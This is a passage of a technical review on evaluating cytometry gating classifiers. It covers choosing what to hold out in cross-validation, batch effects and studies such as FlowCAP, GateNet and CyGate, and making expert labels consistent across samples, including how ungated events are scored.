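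Cheng, Karkhanis and colleagues (2022), in *DGCyTOF*, present a network with three hidden layers and report F-scores of 0.9921 and 0.9992 on two bone marrow data sets. For their "external validation" they split the labelled events at random into equal training and validation halves. External validation normally means testing on data from another source, but the first data set came from one healthy volunteer and the second from two donors, so every validation event came from a donor who also supplied training events.

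Testing on a random half can show whether a network has memorised particular events, which was the stated purpose of checking for overfitting, but not whether the network depends on how one person's cells looked in one run. No split of the first data set could test for this, because all its cells came from one person. With the second data set, the researchers could have trained on one donor and tested on the other.

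Two other choices may have raised the scores. Cheng and colleagues describe the tabulated scores as averages over training and testing data, so they may not come from held-out events alone. They also scored only events that experts had assigned to a population, which in the second data set were 104,184 of 265,627 events (39%). The unassigned events probably include many of the ambiguous cells.

Under the same conditions, DeepCyTOF scored 0.9925 and 0.9990, almost the same as DGCyTOF. Both networks make so few mistakes on this test that it can't show which one a laboratory should choose. Their results on new samples, below, differ clearly.

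### GateNet's test on unseen samples

Fisch and colleagues argue that the FlowCAP split overstates performance because a model never has to correct for differences between samples. They built GateNet to make that correction. For each event it classifies, the network also takes in 1,000 other events drawn at random from the same sample, without their labels. One part of the network processes these context events and averages the results to summarize how the sample is shifted. The last layers combine this summary with the event's own measurements.

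The marker model shows why unlabelled events can help. If the two cell types are equally common, the average reading in a sample is its shift b plus a small error, which has an SD of about 0.035 with 1,000 events. A threshold placed at the average is therefore nearly optimal, and it classifies 97.7% of events correctly in a sample that no expert has labelled. The method is less reliable when the mix of cells varies. If 70% of the cells in a sample belong to the lower type, the average reading is b − 0.4. A threshold there misclassifies more of the lower type, and accuracy falls to 91.9%. GateNet can learn a subtler correction than a plain average, but it also has to distinguish a shifted sample from one with an unusual mix of cells.

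GateNet's use of context events is not leakage, because a laboratory always has all the events of a new sample before anyone gates it.

Fisch and colleagues tested the network with five-fold cross-validation, assigning whole samples to folds. They used only the Normal Donors data set, because the other four FlowCAP data sets lack consistent labels. It has 30 samples, so each network would have trained on about 24 and been scored on the other six. The scores given earlier, a weighted F1 of 0.936 and an unweighted F1 of 0.796, are means over the folds, with SDs of 0.010 and 0.016. Strictly speaking, these are validation scores, because the same folds were also used to try out different parameter settings. The bias is probably small, since the results changed little between settings.

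They ran the same procedure on the hospital data described earlier, which they divided into 18 gating tasks, nine on blood and nine on cerebrospinal fluid. Weighted F1 ranged from 0.910 to 0.998 and unweighted F1 from 0.824 to 0.987. Each sample stayed within a single fold, but different samples from the same patient may have been split across folds.

Fisch and colleagues also varied the number of training samples. They counted GateNet as matching the experts on a task if its median unweighted F1 was above the 25th percentile of the experts' scores, which is a lenient standard. GateNet met it on 7 of the 18 tasks with two training samples and on 17 with ten. Some of the fluid tasks have only a few hundred events per sample, so ten samples could easily supply fewer events than one large blood sample.

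Finally, the study tested DGCyTOF and DeepCyTOF on the same sample-level folds. Both scored below GateNet, and Fisch and colleagues concluded that networks with reported weighted F1 scores above 0.98 do not gate reliably under a realistic split.

The conclusion may well be right, but the size of the drop is hard to interpret because more than the split changed. The published scores are weighted and the new ones are unweighted, and in the first section's invented sample the two measures differed by 0.24 for the same predictions. The data also changed, from mass cytometry to flow cytometry. Fisch and colleagues trained both rival methods with GateNet's optimiser, learning-rate schedule and batch size, which may not suit them. They also describe DeepCyTOF as a network that classifies each event from that event's measurements alone, and don't mention the step that aligns a new sample with the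 training sample. If they left that step out, they tested DeepCyTOF without its correction for batch effects.

### Why the Normal Donors totals do not settle the matter

Weighted total scores on the FlowCAP Normal Donors data barely fell when Fisch and colleagues held out whole samples. RadialSVM scored 0.93 and random forests 0.94 in 2013, and GateNet scored 0.936 in 2023. If event-level splitting had inflated the earlier scores, one would expect a larger fall.

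This doesn't show that the old scores weren't inflated either. GateNet is a much newer kind of model, and it trained on about 1.4 million events from 24 whole samples, compared with about 440,000 in a quarter of the events from 30 samples. It could therefore match the older scores even on a harder test. The two F-measures also differ in detail, because FlowCAP gave each program credit for its best-matching group.

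Another explanation comes from the Challenge 1 baseline, where two programs scored 0.92 on the Normal Donors data without any labels. Labels from the same samples raised the best score by only 0.02, which leaves little room for inflation on this data set. Shulman's third condition, that the real task must be hard, may not hold for the large populations that dominate a weighted score.

The volunteers' cells had gone through a fixation process that makes some populations less distinct, which may also have limited the score. When populations overlap within a sample, knowing which sample a cell came from does not help much in classifying it. If the noise in the marker model has an SD of 1 and the shift an SD of only 0.25, the best threshold for each sample scores 84.1%, and the fixed threshold scores 83.4% on new samples. Both scores are poor, but the event-level score is inflated by only 0.7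 points.

Results could differ for rare populations, because an expert's gate around a few dozen cells depends heavily on the individual sample. GateNet's unweighted F1 of 0.796 shows that it classified these populations less accurately. FlowCAP reported only weighted totals in 2013, so its results can't be compared with that score.

### A classifier on its own sample and on others

*CyGate Provides a Robust Solution for Automatic Gating of Single Cell Cytometry* (Na, Choo and colleagues, 2023) includes the comparison that can't be made from the Normal Donors totals. The researchers used 16 mass cytometry samples from one person, with eight markers and four cell types. One instrument measured the first eight samples together, and a different instrument measured the other eight, which the researchers obtained two months later.

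They first trained a classifier on 25% of the events in sample 2 and tested it on the other 75%, the same proportions as in FlowCAP's Challenge 4. The weighted F-score was 0.994. They then trained a classifier on all the events in sample 2 and applied it to two samples from the later run. The F-score was 0.86 on sample 9 and 0.62 on sample 15.

| Training data | Test data | Weighted F-score |
|---|---|---|
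| 25% of sample 2 | The other 75% of sample 2 | 0.994 |
| All of sample 2 | Sample 9 | 0.86 |
| All of sample 2 | Sample 15 | 0.62 |

The most likely cause of the fall is a batch effect between the two runs, although the person's blood may also have changed somewhat in two months. The fall can't be explained by a shortage of training data, because the classifier that did worse had four times as many events to learn from, or by differences between people, because all the data came from one person.

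The comparison is limited because Na and colleagues don't name the type of classifier and give figures for only two of the later samples. Those figures differ too much to give a good estimate of the average fall.

Training on only one sample also lowers performance substantially. In the marker model, a threshold fitted to one sample loses about 17 points on new samples. About 6 of those points are lost because the threshold was fitted to a single sample, and the other 11 because the test samples are new. The fall from 0.994 to 0.62 probably combines the same two effects, so a laboratory that trains on ten or twenty varied samples should expect a smaller fall.

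### Holding out the sample but not the run

Na and colleagues then compared five gating programs. They trained each program on each of the 16 samples separately and applied every resulting classifier to all 16, which gives 256 scores per program. The programs were CyGate, which they had developed themselves; DeepCyTOF; DGCyTOF; CyAnno, which combines several machine-learning methods; and a 2019 classifier based on linear discriminant analysis (LDA). LDA models each cell type as a cloud of points, with the same shape for every cell type, and draws flat boundaries between the clouds.

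DGCyTOF and LDA gave erratic results on the events in sample 14 that experts had assigned to a cell type, and their scores depended heavily on the training sample. The shift between samples affected LDA even though it is about as simple as a classifier for these data can be. DGCyTOF is the network that scored above 0.99 when it was trained and validated on random halves of the same donors' events.

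About a quarter of the events in these samples are ungated, which means no expert assigned them to a cell type. When the researchers counted "ungated" as a separate category, the scores of all five programs fell. DeepCyTOF's score dropped sharply because it assigned most of the ungated events to known types. Any program that processes a whole tube has to handle such events, so a score that excludes them is too high even when the split is sound.

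With ungated events included, the results also fell into two blocks. DGCyTOF and CyAnno classifiers trained on one of the first eight samples did well on the first eight and poorly on the last eight, and those trained on one of the last eight did the reverse. An evaluator who had only the first eight samples could have split them correctly by sample and still published a score much higher than the classifier would get on the second instrument.

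Half of the scores in an average over the whole grid come from the easier conditions, in which a classifier is tested on the same run it was trained on. Of the 256 scores for each program, 16 come from testing a classifier on its own training sample, 112 from testing it on another sample of the same run, and 128 from testing it on a sample from a new run.

CyGate had the highest average and the least variation. It learns a small decision tree for each cell type from one labelled sample. For a new sample, it gives the events provisional labels, keeps the markers that each tree uses, and moves the cut-off values to fit the provisional groups. Like DeepCyTOF and GateNet, it uses unlabelled events to adjust to a new sample. Its lead deserves some caution, since Na and colleagues developed CyGate on the same three data sets they used to compare it with the other programs, and chose two of its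 distance thresholds by trial. Neither problem affects their finding that the older programs' scores depended on whether the programs had trained on data from the same run.

### Ten mice in one batch

To see what happens without a batch effect, Na and colleagues repeated the procedure on the Samusik data set, which contains bone marrow cells from ten mice, with 39 markers and 24 cell types. The laboratory that produced it had used barcoding, in which technicians give each animal's cells a distinct combination of tags, mix all the cells and measure them in a single batch. They then use the tags to identify which animal each cell came from. Cells that go through the instrument together share its drift, so the technical differences between samples nearly vanish.

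Each program again learned from one sample and classified the others. This time, the scores of all five programs varied little from sample to sample. They varied less across ten mice measured in one batch than across the 16 samples from one person measured in two runs, even though the mouse data had six times as many cell types to tell apart.

In the marker model, barcoding shrinks the part of the shift that comes from the instrument and the staining but leaves the biological part. The results suggest that this part was small in the mice. Patients probably differ more from one another than laboratory mice do, since they vary in age, illness and treatment.

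A third data set contains bone marrow cells from two healthy people, and Na and colleagues also describe it as barcoded. CyAnno did well on the mice but not on these two donors, so a shared batch is not always enough for a classifier to generalize from one individual to another.

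## Decide what to hold out: cells, samples, patients, runs or laboratories

The classifiers that Na and colleagues tested transferred well between ten mice from one batch, but several failed to transfer between two runs of one person's blood. Neither result could have been predicted from the other. The evaluator therefore has to keep each sample on one side of the split and also decide, based on the claim the score has to support, whether the two sides may share patients, runs or laboratories.

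### From the claim to the split

It helps to write the claim as a sentence that covers both the classifier's labelled training data and the data it will be used on, such as "After training on samples our clinic gated last year, the program gates samples from patients who arrive this year." The evaluator can then check, for each unit, whether the training data will include labelled events from it. In this example, the sample, patient and run will be new, but the laboratory won't be. The test samples should therefore share no patient or run with the training samples, though they may come from the same laboratory.

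The table applies this reasoning to five uses of a gating program.

| Use | What to hold out | What the score does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Finish gating a sample that an expert has partly gated | Some of the events in each sample | Performance on any sample without labels |
| Gate a new sample from a patient in the training data | Whole samples, and the latest ones if patients return over time | Performance on other patients |
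| Gate a sample from a new patient | Every sample from a patient | Performance on a new run or instrument, if the same runs supplied both sides |
| Gate samples from a new run or instrument | Every sample from that run or instrument | Performance on new patients, if the same patients appear in several runs; performance in another laboratory |
| Gate samples from a new laboratory | Every sample from that laboratory | Performance on new patients, if laboratories shared specimens; performance in laboratories with different antibodies or a different mix of patients |

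A split lower in the table does not automatically cover the uses above it. In the nine-laboratory standardisation experiment, every laboratory stained cells from the same three donors. Holding out one laboratory would therefore test the classifier on new staining and a new instrument, but on donors already in the training data. A claim about new patients in a new laboratory requires holding out both, which is harder to arrange when several laboratories measure samples from the same patients.

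Holding out the largest unit is not always the best choice. A hospital that will only ever use the program on its own instrument will have labels from that instrument, so a split that withholds them from training underestimates how well the program will do there. Large units are also scarce. A data set with thousands of events in each of 60 samples may come from only two laboratories, and a score from one held-out laboratory is weak evidence of how the program will do in another.

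### When a shared unit is not leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan count dependence between training and test records as leakage unless the scientific claim is about data with the same dependence. One of their examples is a histopathology study (microscopic examination of tissue) in which the same patients supplied training and test data. The study's claim was about predicting gene mutations in new patients, so the split counted as leakage. The same split could have supported a claim about further tissue from the patients already in the study.

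In the debate in Little and colleagues, Gaël Varoquaux explains that cross-validation is meant to estimate a classifier's expected error, averaged over possible training sets and new data. If the classifier will be used on new patients, the average must also run over patients, so all of a patient's records must stay on the same side of the split. Each patient should have records on both sides if the classifier will be used on patients already in the training data, because the average is then conditional on who they are.

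Swelam and colleagues' audit of time-series data sets gives two rules. If a program must recognise a class in people who were not in its training data, each person should be on only one side of the split. If it must re-identify known people, everyone should be on both sides, with new recordings in the test set. Two data sets in the archive, both built from muscle signals of the same five people gripping objects, each break one of the rules. In the first, the task is to recognise the type of grasp, but all five people appear in both training and test data. In the second, the task is to recognise the person, so all five should appear in both, but each had only one recording session, and the archive shuffled repetitions from that session between the two sides. A high score on this second data set could come from something specific to that day, such as electrode placement.

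The exception allows training and test data to share a unit only if the test matches how the program will be used on that unit. The most common mistake is to ignore the order of measurements in time. Suppose a clinic wants to predict whether a known patient will deteriorate. A random split of that patient's visits puts some training visits after the test visit, so the program predicts the past from the future. Saeb and his co-authors make this point in their contribution to the debate, and they and Varoquaux agree that the test should use measurements of the same patient taken after the training data. The earlier review of published studies by Saeb and colleagues left out "personal" models, which developers train and test on one individual at a time.

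The exception can justify almost any split if the evaluator may choose the claim afterwards. For instance, FlowCAP's Challenge 4 becomes a fair test if someone later says the program is meant to finish half-gated samples, but few laboratories need that done. Swelam and colleagues found a similar problem in three of the archive's data sets, which come from an experiment on 52 pigs. The original researchers wanted to detect bleeding, but the archive's task is to identify which pig produced the recording. Even a flawless split for that task would not measure how well a program detects bleeding.

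### Little's case against always holding out people

Max Little goes beyond the underfitting argument described earlier, arguing that holding out people can be wrong in principle. Suppose each record comes from picking a person at random from a fixed group and then drawing a measurement from that person's own distribution. Statisticians call this a mixture model. The records cluster by person, but they are still independent and identically distributed, so a random split is valid. If the evaluator instead holds out one person, the test set contains only that person's cluster and the training set contains none of it. The two sets then have different distributions, and the usual theory of cross-validation doesn't apply.

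To support the model, Little uses recordings from a study of speech tests for tracking Parkinson's disease remotely. For one speech feature, each person's distribution of values differed significantly from everybody else's. A person's successive recordings were almost uncorrelated, with an average correlation of 0.06. He concludes that the recordings were effectively independent, which removes the main reason for holding people out.

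The marker model predicts both findings, though, and in that model a random split gives a badly wrong estimate of performance on new samples. Cells in one sample vary independently around the sample's shift, so successive cells are uncorrelated once that shift is fixed, even though the intraclass correlation is 0.69. Serial correlation within one person is measured around that person's own average, so it doesn't reflect what all of that person's records share.

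The remaining disagreement is about where future records come from. In Little's model they come from people already in the training data, and for that use he is right. For a diagnostic test they come from people nobody has measured yet. Each new person will differ from the people in the training data, just as each held-out person does, so the evaluation should include the mismatch he objects to. Although the marker model's fixed threshold does far better on some samples than on others, its average accuracy over many held-out samples approaches its expected accuracy on a new one.

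That average is only right if the people in the study resemble the people the program will serve, a condition Saeb and his co-authors accept in their reply. They add that a score from held-out people can still be too high if developers keep trying ideas on the same people, because their choices will slowly come to fit those people.

The underfitting that worries Little does occur, but it is usually small. Holding out one sample tests a classifier trained on one sample fewer than the final version. In the marker model with two samples, the pooled threshold scores 80.3% when trained on one and tested on the other, but would score 83.0% on new samples if trained on both, so the estimate is 2.7 points too low. With ten samples, it is about 0.1 points too low. The event-level score, by contrast, is 8.5 points too high with two samples.

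*Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation*, a study predicting the survival of 24 minipigs from three blood samples each, describes running both record-wise and subject-wise cross-validation as current best practice. It treats the record-wise score as too high and the subject-wise score as too low. The two scores are far from equally good as bounds, so averaging them would be a mistake. If the claim is about new animals or new patients, the score from held-out subjects should be the main result.

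Little makes a stronger argument about confounds, which are differences between groups that are unrelated to the condition itself. He imagines a data set in which all the healthy people are younger than the ill ones. A classifier could learn to detect age and still pass a test on held-out people, because they have the same age pattern. Readers might even trust the result more because the evaluator had held people out. A cytometry clinic would have the same problem if it ran every patient on one instrument and every control on another. If the evaluator held out people, the classifier could still identify the diagnosis from the instrument. If the evaluator held out an instrument, the training set would contain only patients or only controls. No split of those data can fix the problem, so the clinic would have to collect more.

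Varoquaux agrees that a different split can measure a confound's effect but can't remove it. He describes a study in which researchers predicted people's ages from brain scans. Older people tend to move more in the scanner, which alters the images, so the researchers also tested the predictions on a subset of scans chosen so that age and movement were uncorrelated. Selecting this subset discards data, however.

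Little suggests running both record-wise and subject-wise splits and looking for an unexpected gap, which may mean that the classifier is recognising people. This is good advice for a developer. For anyone who has to publish a single number about a diagnostic test, Saeb and his co-authors are more persuasive in arguing for a subject-wise split.

### Different samples, same person

Many cytometry data sets contain several samples per person, and their descriptions often leave out how many. The table shows what holding out single samples would test in four of the data sets discussed so far.

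| Data | Samples | Individuals | What is new in a held-out sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital blood samples (Fisch and colleagues) | 64 | At most 55 | The tube, and usually the patient; run not stated |
| Normal Donors (FlowCAP) | 30 | Not stated | The tube; donor and run not stated |
| Two-run mass cytometry data (Na and colleagues) | 16 | 1 | The tube, and the run if training used the other run |
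| Mouse bone marrow (Na and colleagues) | 10 | 10 | The animal, but not the run |

Fisch and colleagues don't say whether they kept each patient's samples in one fold, or how they distributed samples over runs. Shared patients could have inflated the score only slightly. If all 55 patients gave blood, at most 18 of the 64 blood samples belong to a patient with another sample in the set. Random assignment to five folds puts two samples from the same patient in different folds about four times in five, so around 15 test samples would have come from a patient the network had trained on. Even if the network scored five points higher on those, the average over all 64 would rise by only about one point.

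However, all of the hospital samples came from a single centre. Fisch and colleagues suggest that their network could standardise gating across centres with different cytometers, but the paper includes no test of a trained network on a second centre's data. For the Normal Donors data, they trained new networks. This result is useful, but it shows only that the method works on another laboratory's data if an expert there gates some samples first.

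Donor overlap could matter more in the Normal Donors data. The laboratory was studying how cells from healthy volunteers respond to various stimuli, so the same donor's cells may well be in several tubes. Ten donors with three stimuli each would give 30 samples, but FlowCAP's organisers don't give the number of donors. They note that the stimulation was too short for surface markers to change, so two tubes from one donor could look nearly alike on those markers. A sample-level split could then put one tube in the training data and the other in the test data.

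The same doubt applies to other FlowCAP data. The graft-versus-host samples came from patients before and after a transplant, and the West Nile samples were patients' cells stimulated with different pieces of the virus's protein. Either design could yield several samples per patient.

The 16 mass cytometry samples in Na and colleagues are the extreme case because they all come from one person. They test how well a classifier tolerates technical shifts between runs, not differences between people. Elsewhere, Na and colleagues describe all three of their data sets as "composed of multiple individuals", which contradicts their more specific account of the 16 samples. A reader who relied on the general description would mistake the scores for evidence about new patients. The barcoded mouse data have the opposite limitation because they come from different animals in a single batch. None of the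 paper's comparisons shows how well a classifier performs on a new person and a new run at once, which is what most clinics would need.

Overlap is more serious when the classifier labels patients instead of cells. *cytoGPNet*, which introduces a model for predicting clinical outcomes from repeated samples, uses a data set with three to five files from each of 20 patients, 11 of whom had cytomegalovirus in their blood. Every file from a patient has the same label, so a classifier could score well on a file-level split by recognising patients, as in the coin-toss example.

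### FlowCAP-II: half the subjects held out

The FlowCAP organisers avoided that mistake in their second contest, in which programs labelled whole samples. For each of three data sets, they gave entrants the correct labels for half of the cases and tested them on the other half. The results were very different across the three data sets.

The leukaemia data covered 359 people, 43 of whom had acute myeloid leukaemia. The laboratory had divided each person's blood or bone marrow among eight tubes, giving 2,872 files. A random split of the files would have put tubes from the same person in both the training and test sets. The organisers split by person, and 12 of the 25 programs classified everyone correctly. Another eight made a single mistake, all on the same borderline patient, whose share of immature cells was below the 20% needed for a diagnosis. A program that called everybody healthy would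 have been 88% accurate but had an F-measure of 0 for leukaemia, so the perfect F-measures are not a result of most people being healthy.

The organisers concluded that diagnostic laboratories could now use such programs routinely. The evidence supports this for the laboratory that supplied the data. All the samples came from one reference laboratory within one year, so the test patients were new, but the staining protocol and the laboratory's habits were probably the same as in training. The organisers tested on samples 180 to 359 and don't say whether the samples were numbered in order of collection. If they were, the test also covered some drift over time.

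The task in the second data set was to identify which six-month-old infants had been exposed to HIV in the womb without becoming infected. It had 20 exposed and 24 unexposed infants. Most of the programs predicted the training labels accurately, but on the 22 test infants the eight entrants got between 8 and 14 right. Random guessing would get at least 14 right about one time in seven, so a best score of 14 among eight entrants is no sign of skill. The organisers suggest that exposure several months earlier may leave no lasting trace in the blood cells these markers can detect. With only 22 training infants and a great many cell populations to choose from, a program can find some that separate the two groups by chance, and only testing on infants it hasn't seen will show that the separation was a coincidence.

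In the third data set, 48 people had received an experimental HIV vaccine, and a laboratory exposed each person's T cells to two different HIV proteins. The programs had to identify which protein each sample was exposed to. Because each person supplied samples of both kinds, recognising the person did not help predict the label. Several programs made no errors, slightly outperforming the gates experts had drawn by hand.

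The organisers then noticed that some stimulated samples had been paired with control samples from a different experimental run. When they removed those cases, manual gating did as well as the programs. They took this to mean that the programs coped better with technical variation. Another possible explanation is that some programs had picked up differences between runs. Splitting by person doesn't prevent this if samples from the same run are in both halves. Four of the eight programs that directly identified the features they relied on had selected helper T cells that make interleukin-2, a signalling protein. Earlier manual analysis had linked these cells to the vaccine response, which favours the organisers' interpretation. A test on held-out runs would have been stronger evidence, but the organisers don't report one.

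### Holding out whole studies

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2020) held out whole studies in *A robust and interpretable end-to-end deep learning model for cytometry data*. They wanted to use mass cytometry of blood cells to detect latent infection with cytomegalovirus (CMV), a common virus that stays in the body for life, usually without symptoms. They combined 472 samples from nine studies, keeping the 27 measurements that all nine had in common. They trained on seven studies, validated on an eighth and tested on the ninth. Neither the validation study nor the test study shared subjects with any other study.

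Studies are worth holding out in these data because they differ a great deal. *VoxelCoder*, a later paper on aligning batches, reanalyses the same 472 samples and finds that they cluster by study before alignment. Hu and colleagues attribute most of the variation in their raw data to technical differences between studies. Their network still reached an AUC of 0.94 on the held-out study, compared with 0.85 to 0.88 for three older methods.

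Using a separate study for validation was as important as using one for the test. The researchers chose the network's size and learning rate by its performance on a study it hadn't trained on, which favoured settings that carry over to new studies. Had they validated on random samples from the training studies, they could have chosen settings that carry over poorly, like the developer in the marker model who picks no regularisation.

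Hu and colleagues also repeated the experiment ten times, randomly assigning studies to training, validation and testing each time. The AUC ranged from 0.93 to 0.97. These results are weaker confirmation than they seem, because several of the other seven studies had subjects in common. In some runs, people in the test study may also have been in the training data, and their CMV status would seldom have changed. The paper doesn't say whether such people were removed. The original 0.94 is the cleaner estimate, and it is near the bottom of the range.

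Hu's *Diagnose Latent Cytomegalovirus Using CyTOF Data and Deep Learning* comes with code and a table listing each sample's study, file name and CMV result. Splitting by study therefore takes only a few lines of code. The table has no column for the subject, so it is hard to check from the packaged data whether a split keeps each subject's samples together.

The AUC of 0.94 also leaves part of the claim untested, because it comes from a single held-out study. The nine studies may also represent very few laboratories, since the paper thanks only two researchers for sharing the measurements. CMV infection was associated with age and race in these data, which is the kind of confound Little's argument warns about. A network that partly detected age would keep some of its accuracy in any new study where older people are more often infected. Adding age, sex and race to the network's inputs gave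 an AUC of 0.92, which was no improvement. This could mean that the network's accuracy did not depend on demographic information, or that the network was already inferring that information from the cells.

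## Make labels mean the same thing in every sample

Whichever unit an evaluator holds out, the test works only if each label refers to the same cell type in the training and held-out data. Most of the FlowCAP-I data sets don't meet this condition.

### Codes that change from sample to sample

FlowCAP's expert labels are numbers, and the same cell population can have different numbers in different samples. In the stem cell transplant data, for example, the population with the lowest forward scatter is "2" in one sample and "3" in others. Fisch and colleagues plotted three samples from each data set and found the same problem in the graft-versus-host, lymphoma and West Nile data. Only the Normal Donors labels were consistent.

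An event-level split can hide labels that change meaning between samples. A program that fits each sample separately learns from a sample's training events that its low-scatter cells are labeled "2", and the test events from that sample use the same label. Under a sample-level split, the program has to apply labels learned from one sample to another, where they may mean something different.

Fisch and colleagues write that the inconsistency does no harm when training and test events share a sample. That is true of programs that fit each sample separately or can tell the samples apart. But if two populations have swapped codes in a third of the samples, a single model that can't tell the samples apart can at best learn the majority codes. It will then mislabel both populations in a third of the samples, even if it recognises the cell types perfectly. The decision tree from the marker model,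 which can identify each sample by its background channel, would learn every sample's codes and score 100% on held-out events from the same samples. On a new sample, it would apply the codes of the most similar training sample and be right about 56% of the time.

That fall from 100% to 56% comes from a fault in the label file, not from batch effects or biology. An evaluator who compared the two splits on such data would wrongly attribute it to the classifier.

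### The clustering F-measure

FlowCAP's organisers had a good reason to tolerate arbitrary codes. Most of their entrants used clustering, which sorts events into groups without naming the groups, so the score could not depend on names. Let c_i be the expert's populations, k_j the program's groups and N the number of events. F(c_i, k_j) is the F1 score that group k_j would get if it had the name of population c_i. The total is

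F(C, K) = Σ_i (|c_i| / N) × max_j F(c_i, k_j).

Taking the maximum gives each expert population the score of its best-fitting group. Renumbering the groups or the expert's populations leaves the total unchanged, so nobody could have detected the inconsistent codes from a FlowCAP score.

Suppose the expert used 1 for helper T cells and 2 for cytotoxic T cells in sample A, but used the opposite codes in sample B. A classifier trained on sample A could recognise every one of these cells in sample B correctly, yet all its predictions for them would be scored as wrong.

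| Cell type | Events in sample B | Expert's code | Classifier's code | F1 by code | Best-match F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper T cell | 6,000 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cytotoxic T cell | 4,000 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The expert and the classifier never give an event the same code, so the F1 score is 0, weighted or unweighted. The clustering F-measure is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1, because it matches groups by the events they contain. For example, the expert's population 2 and the classifier's group 1 contain the same 6,000 events.

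A score of 0 would at least make an evaluator suspicious, but swapped codes are harder to notice when the codes for most other populations match. If a classifier recognises eight populations perfectly, but two of them, with 1% of the events each, have swapped codes, its weighted F1 is 0.98 and its unweighted F1 is 0.75. Most readers would conclude that it struggles with rare cells. A table of the expert's labels against the classifier's shows the cause, because nearly all the events of each rare population are in the other's column.

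The best-match rule is also lenient for a reason unrelated to codes, because two expert populations can match the same group. If a program lumps two equal populations together, each gets a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, and the weighted F1 is 0.667. If the program had to name the group, only one population could match the name, and the weighted F1 would be 0.333. FlowCAP's organisers describe a stem cell sample in which the expert had gated four populations. When a clustering program returned three groups instead of four, its score fell by less than 0.05.

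### Matching after the fact

Matching groups to expert labels at scoring time is fair if a person will name the groups in practice, as an immunologist does by looking at each cluster's markers. A classifier is supposed to supply the names itself, and matching hides its naming errors. For example, if someone swaps the CD4 and CD8 columns when exporting a file, the classifier will call every helper cell cytotoxic and every cytotoxic cell helper. Its best-match score will still be 1, but the report will have the two counts reversed.

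Matching also uses the test labels to make a choice that favours the classifier, separately for each sample. Other choices made this way inflate scores too. For example, the paper on *optimalFlow* tabulates, for each of 13 test samples, the best result among several combinations of clustering method, template and classifier. The best combination differs from sample to sample, and identifying it requires the expert's labels, which a laboratory wouldn't have for a new, ungated sample.

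The evaluator should align the expert's codes across samples before anyone sees a prediction, and not change the alignment afterward. An ordinary F1 score that matches labels by name is then the right measure for a classifier.

### One list of populations for every sample

The alignment starts with a list of populations, each defined by its markers instead of a number. Caligola, Giacobazzi and colleagues (2024), in *GateMeClass*, present a classifier that works from a table of this kind. For each cell type and marker, the table says whether the marker is positive, negative, intermediate or irrelevant. An evaluator can use the same format to translate each sample's codes:

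| Shared name | Definition | Code in sample A | Code in sample B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper T cell | CD3+, CD4+, CD8− | 1 | 2 |
| Cytotoxic T cell | CD3+, CD4−, CD8+ | 2 | 1 |
| B cell | CD3−, CD19+ | 3 | none |
| Ungated | in no gate | 0 | 0 |

The evaluator fills in the last two columns by plotting each coded population on the defining markers. A program can propose the translation. The *optimalFlow* paper describes relabelling as a matching problem, in which an algorithm pairs populations from two samples so that the paired ones are as similar as possible. A person should check the result, because a batch effect can move one population to where another used to be, and a rule that pairs everything will pair even a population that has no true match.

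The list should also fix the order of the gates. Friedrich, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ConvexGating infers gating strategies from clusters in single cell cytometry data*, point out that people usually draw the T-cell gate before the monocyte gate. A monocyte that falls inside the T-cell gate can't be labeled a monocyte later. Two experts who use the same definitions but apply the gates in a different order will therefore label some events differently.

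Samples from different sources often have labels at different levels of detail. Caligola and colleagues trained their classifier on a published COVID-19 cohort and tested it on three blood samples they had gated themselves. The cohort's labels were finer, so they merged effector memory T cells, for example, into the broader CD4+ and CD8+ T-cell classes. On the merged labels, accuracy was 98.8% and median F1 was 0.96.

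Merging labels makes a task easier, so the score depends on how finely the cells are labelled. On one bone marrow data set, Caligola and colleagues followed an earlier method in merging several cell types into an "unknown" class, including monocytes with intermediate CD11b. When they kept those monocytes separate, their F1 was 0.63. An evaluator should choose the merges from the marker panel and the intended use, before seeing any scores. Reporting scores at more than one level of detail also helps. Friedrich and colleagues harmonised their labels into three levels: valid cell or debris, major cell types, and subtypes.

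### Populations missing from some samples

When a population has no code in a sample, either the cells weren't there or the expert didn't gate them. FlowCAP's organisers found that the laboratories supplying their data had tended to gate only the cells relevant to their own studies. If a sample contains B cells that nobody gated, a classifier that correctly identifies them will lose precision. The remedy is to have an expert gate them, or to relabel the B cells in every sample as "ungated" and stop claiming that the classifier finds B cells.

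If the cells really are absent, their name should stay on the list so that a classifier that reports them anyway is penalised. The *optimalFlow* paper uses a strict version of this rule alongside the clustering F-measure. It takes the median F1 over cell types, scoring 0 for every type that appears in only one of the two labellings. A single event assigned to an absent population then lowers the score as much as missing a whole population, so it would be sensible to require a minimum count before treating a type as present.

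Deleting the awkward populations is easier, but it makes the score too high. DeepCyTOF gained its advantage in the comparison with *optimalFlow* this way, because it never had to label a type that some samples lacked. A classifier that must assign each event to a known type will mislabel every event of a type it never saw in training, so if such events make up 10% of a sample, its accuracy can't exceed 90% unless they are deleted.

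Despite this advantage, DeepCyTOF had an average clustering F-measure of 0.86 on the six samples it hadn't learned from, while *optimalFlow* averaged 0.97 on the complete versions of the same six. The cut can't explain DeepCyTOF's lower score, but the difference in training data may, because DeepCyTOF learned from one labelled sample and *optimalFlow* drew on a database of 27.

Caligola and colleagues made a smaller cut when they stopped the classifier from choosing cell types that were absent from their test samples. This is fair if the new panel lacks the markers for those types, because a laboratory would know that in advance, but it makes the test too easy if the samples just happened not to contain those cells.

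Cell types missing from the training data can be the ones that matter most. One of the *optimalFlow* test samples comes from a patient with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, and its expert labels include an abnormal population. A comparison limited to the types that patients share with healthy donors would drop the cancer cells.

### Ungated events

How to treat ungated events is the largest labelling decision in many data sets. They make up a quarter of the two-run mass cytometry data, and Na and colleagues report 61% in the mouse data and 38% in the bone marrow data from two people. The last two figures may be swapped, because by Cheng and colleagues' count, 61% of events are ungated in what appears to be the same two-person data set.

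The drop in every program's score when Na and colleagues counted these events is easy to reproduce on paper. Take a program that recognises every gated cell perfectly but never answers "ungated". Suppose 25% of events are ungated and the program spreads them over the known types in proportion to size. There are three ways to score it:

| Treatment of ungated events | Weighted F1 if 25% are ungated | Weighted F1 if 61% are ungated |
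|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Count them as false positives only | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Count them as a class of their own | 0.64 | 0.22 |

All three rows describe the same predictions. In the middle row, recall is still 1, but precision falls to 0.75 or 0.39. In the bottom row, the ungated class also contributes an F1 of 0, weighted by its share.

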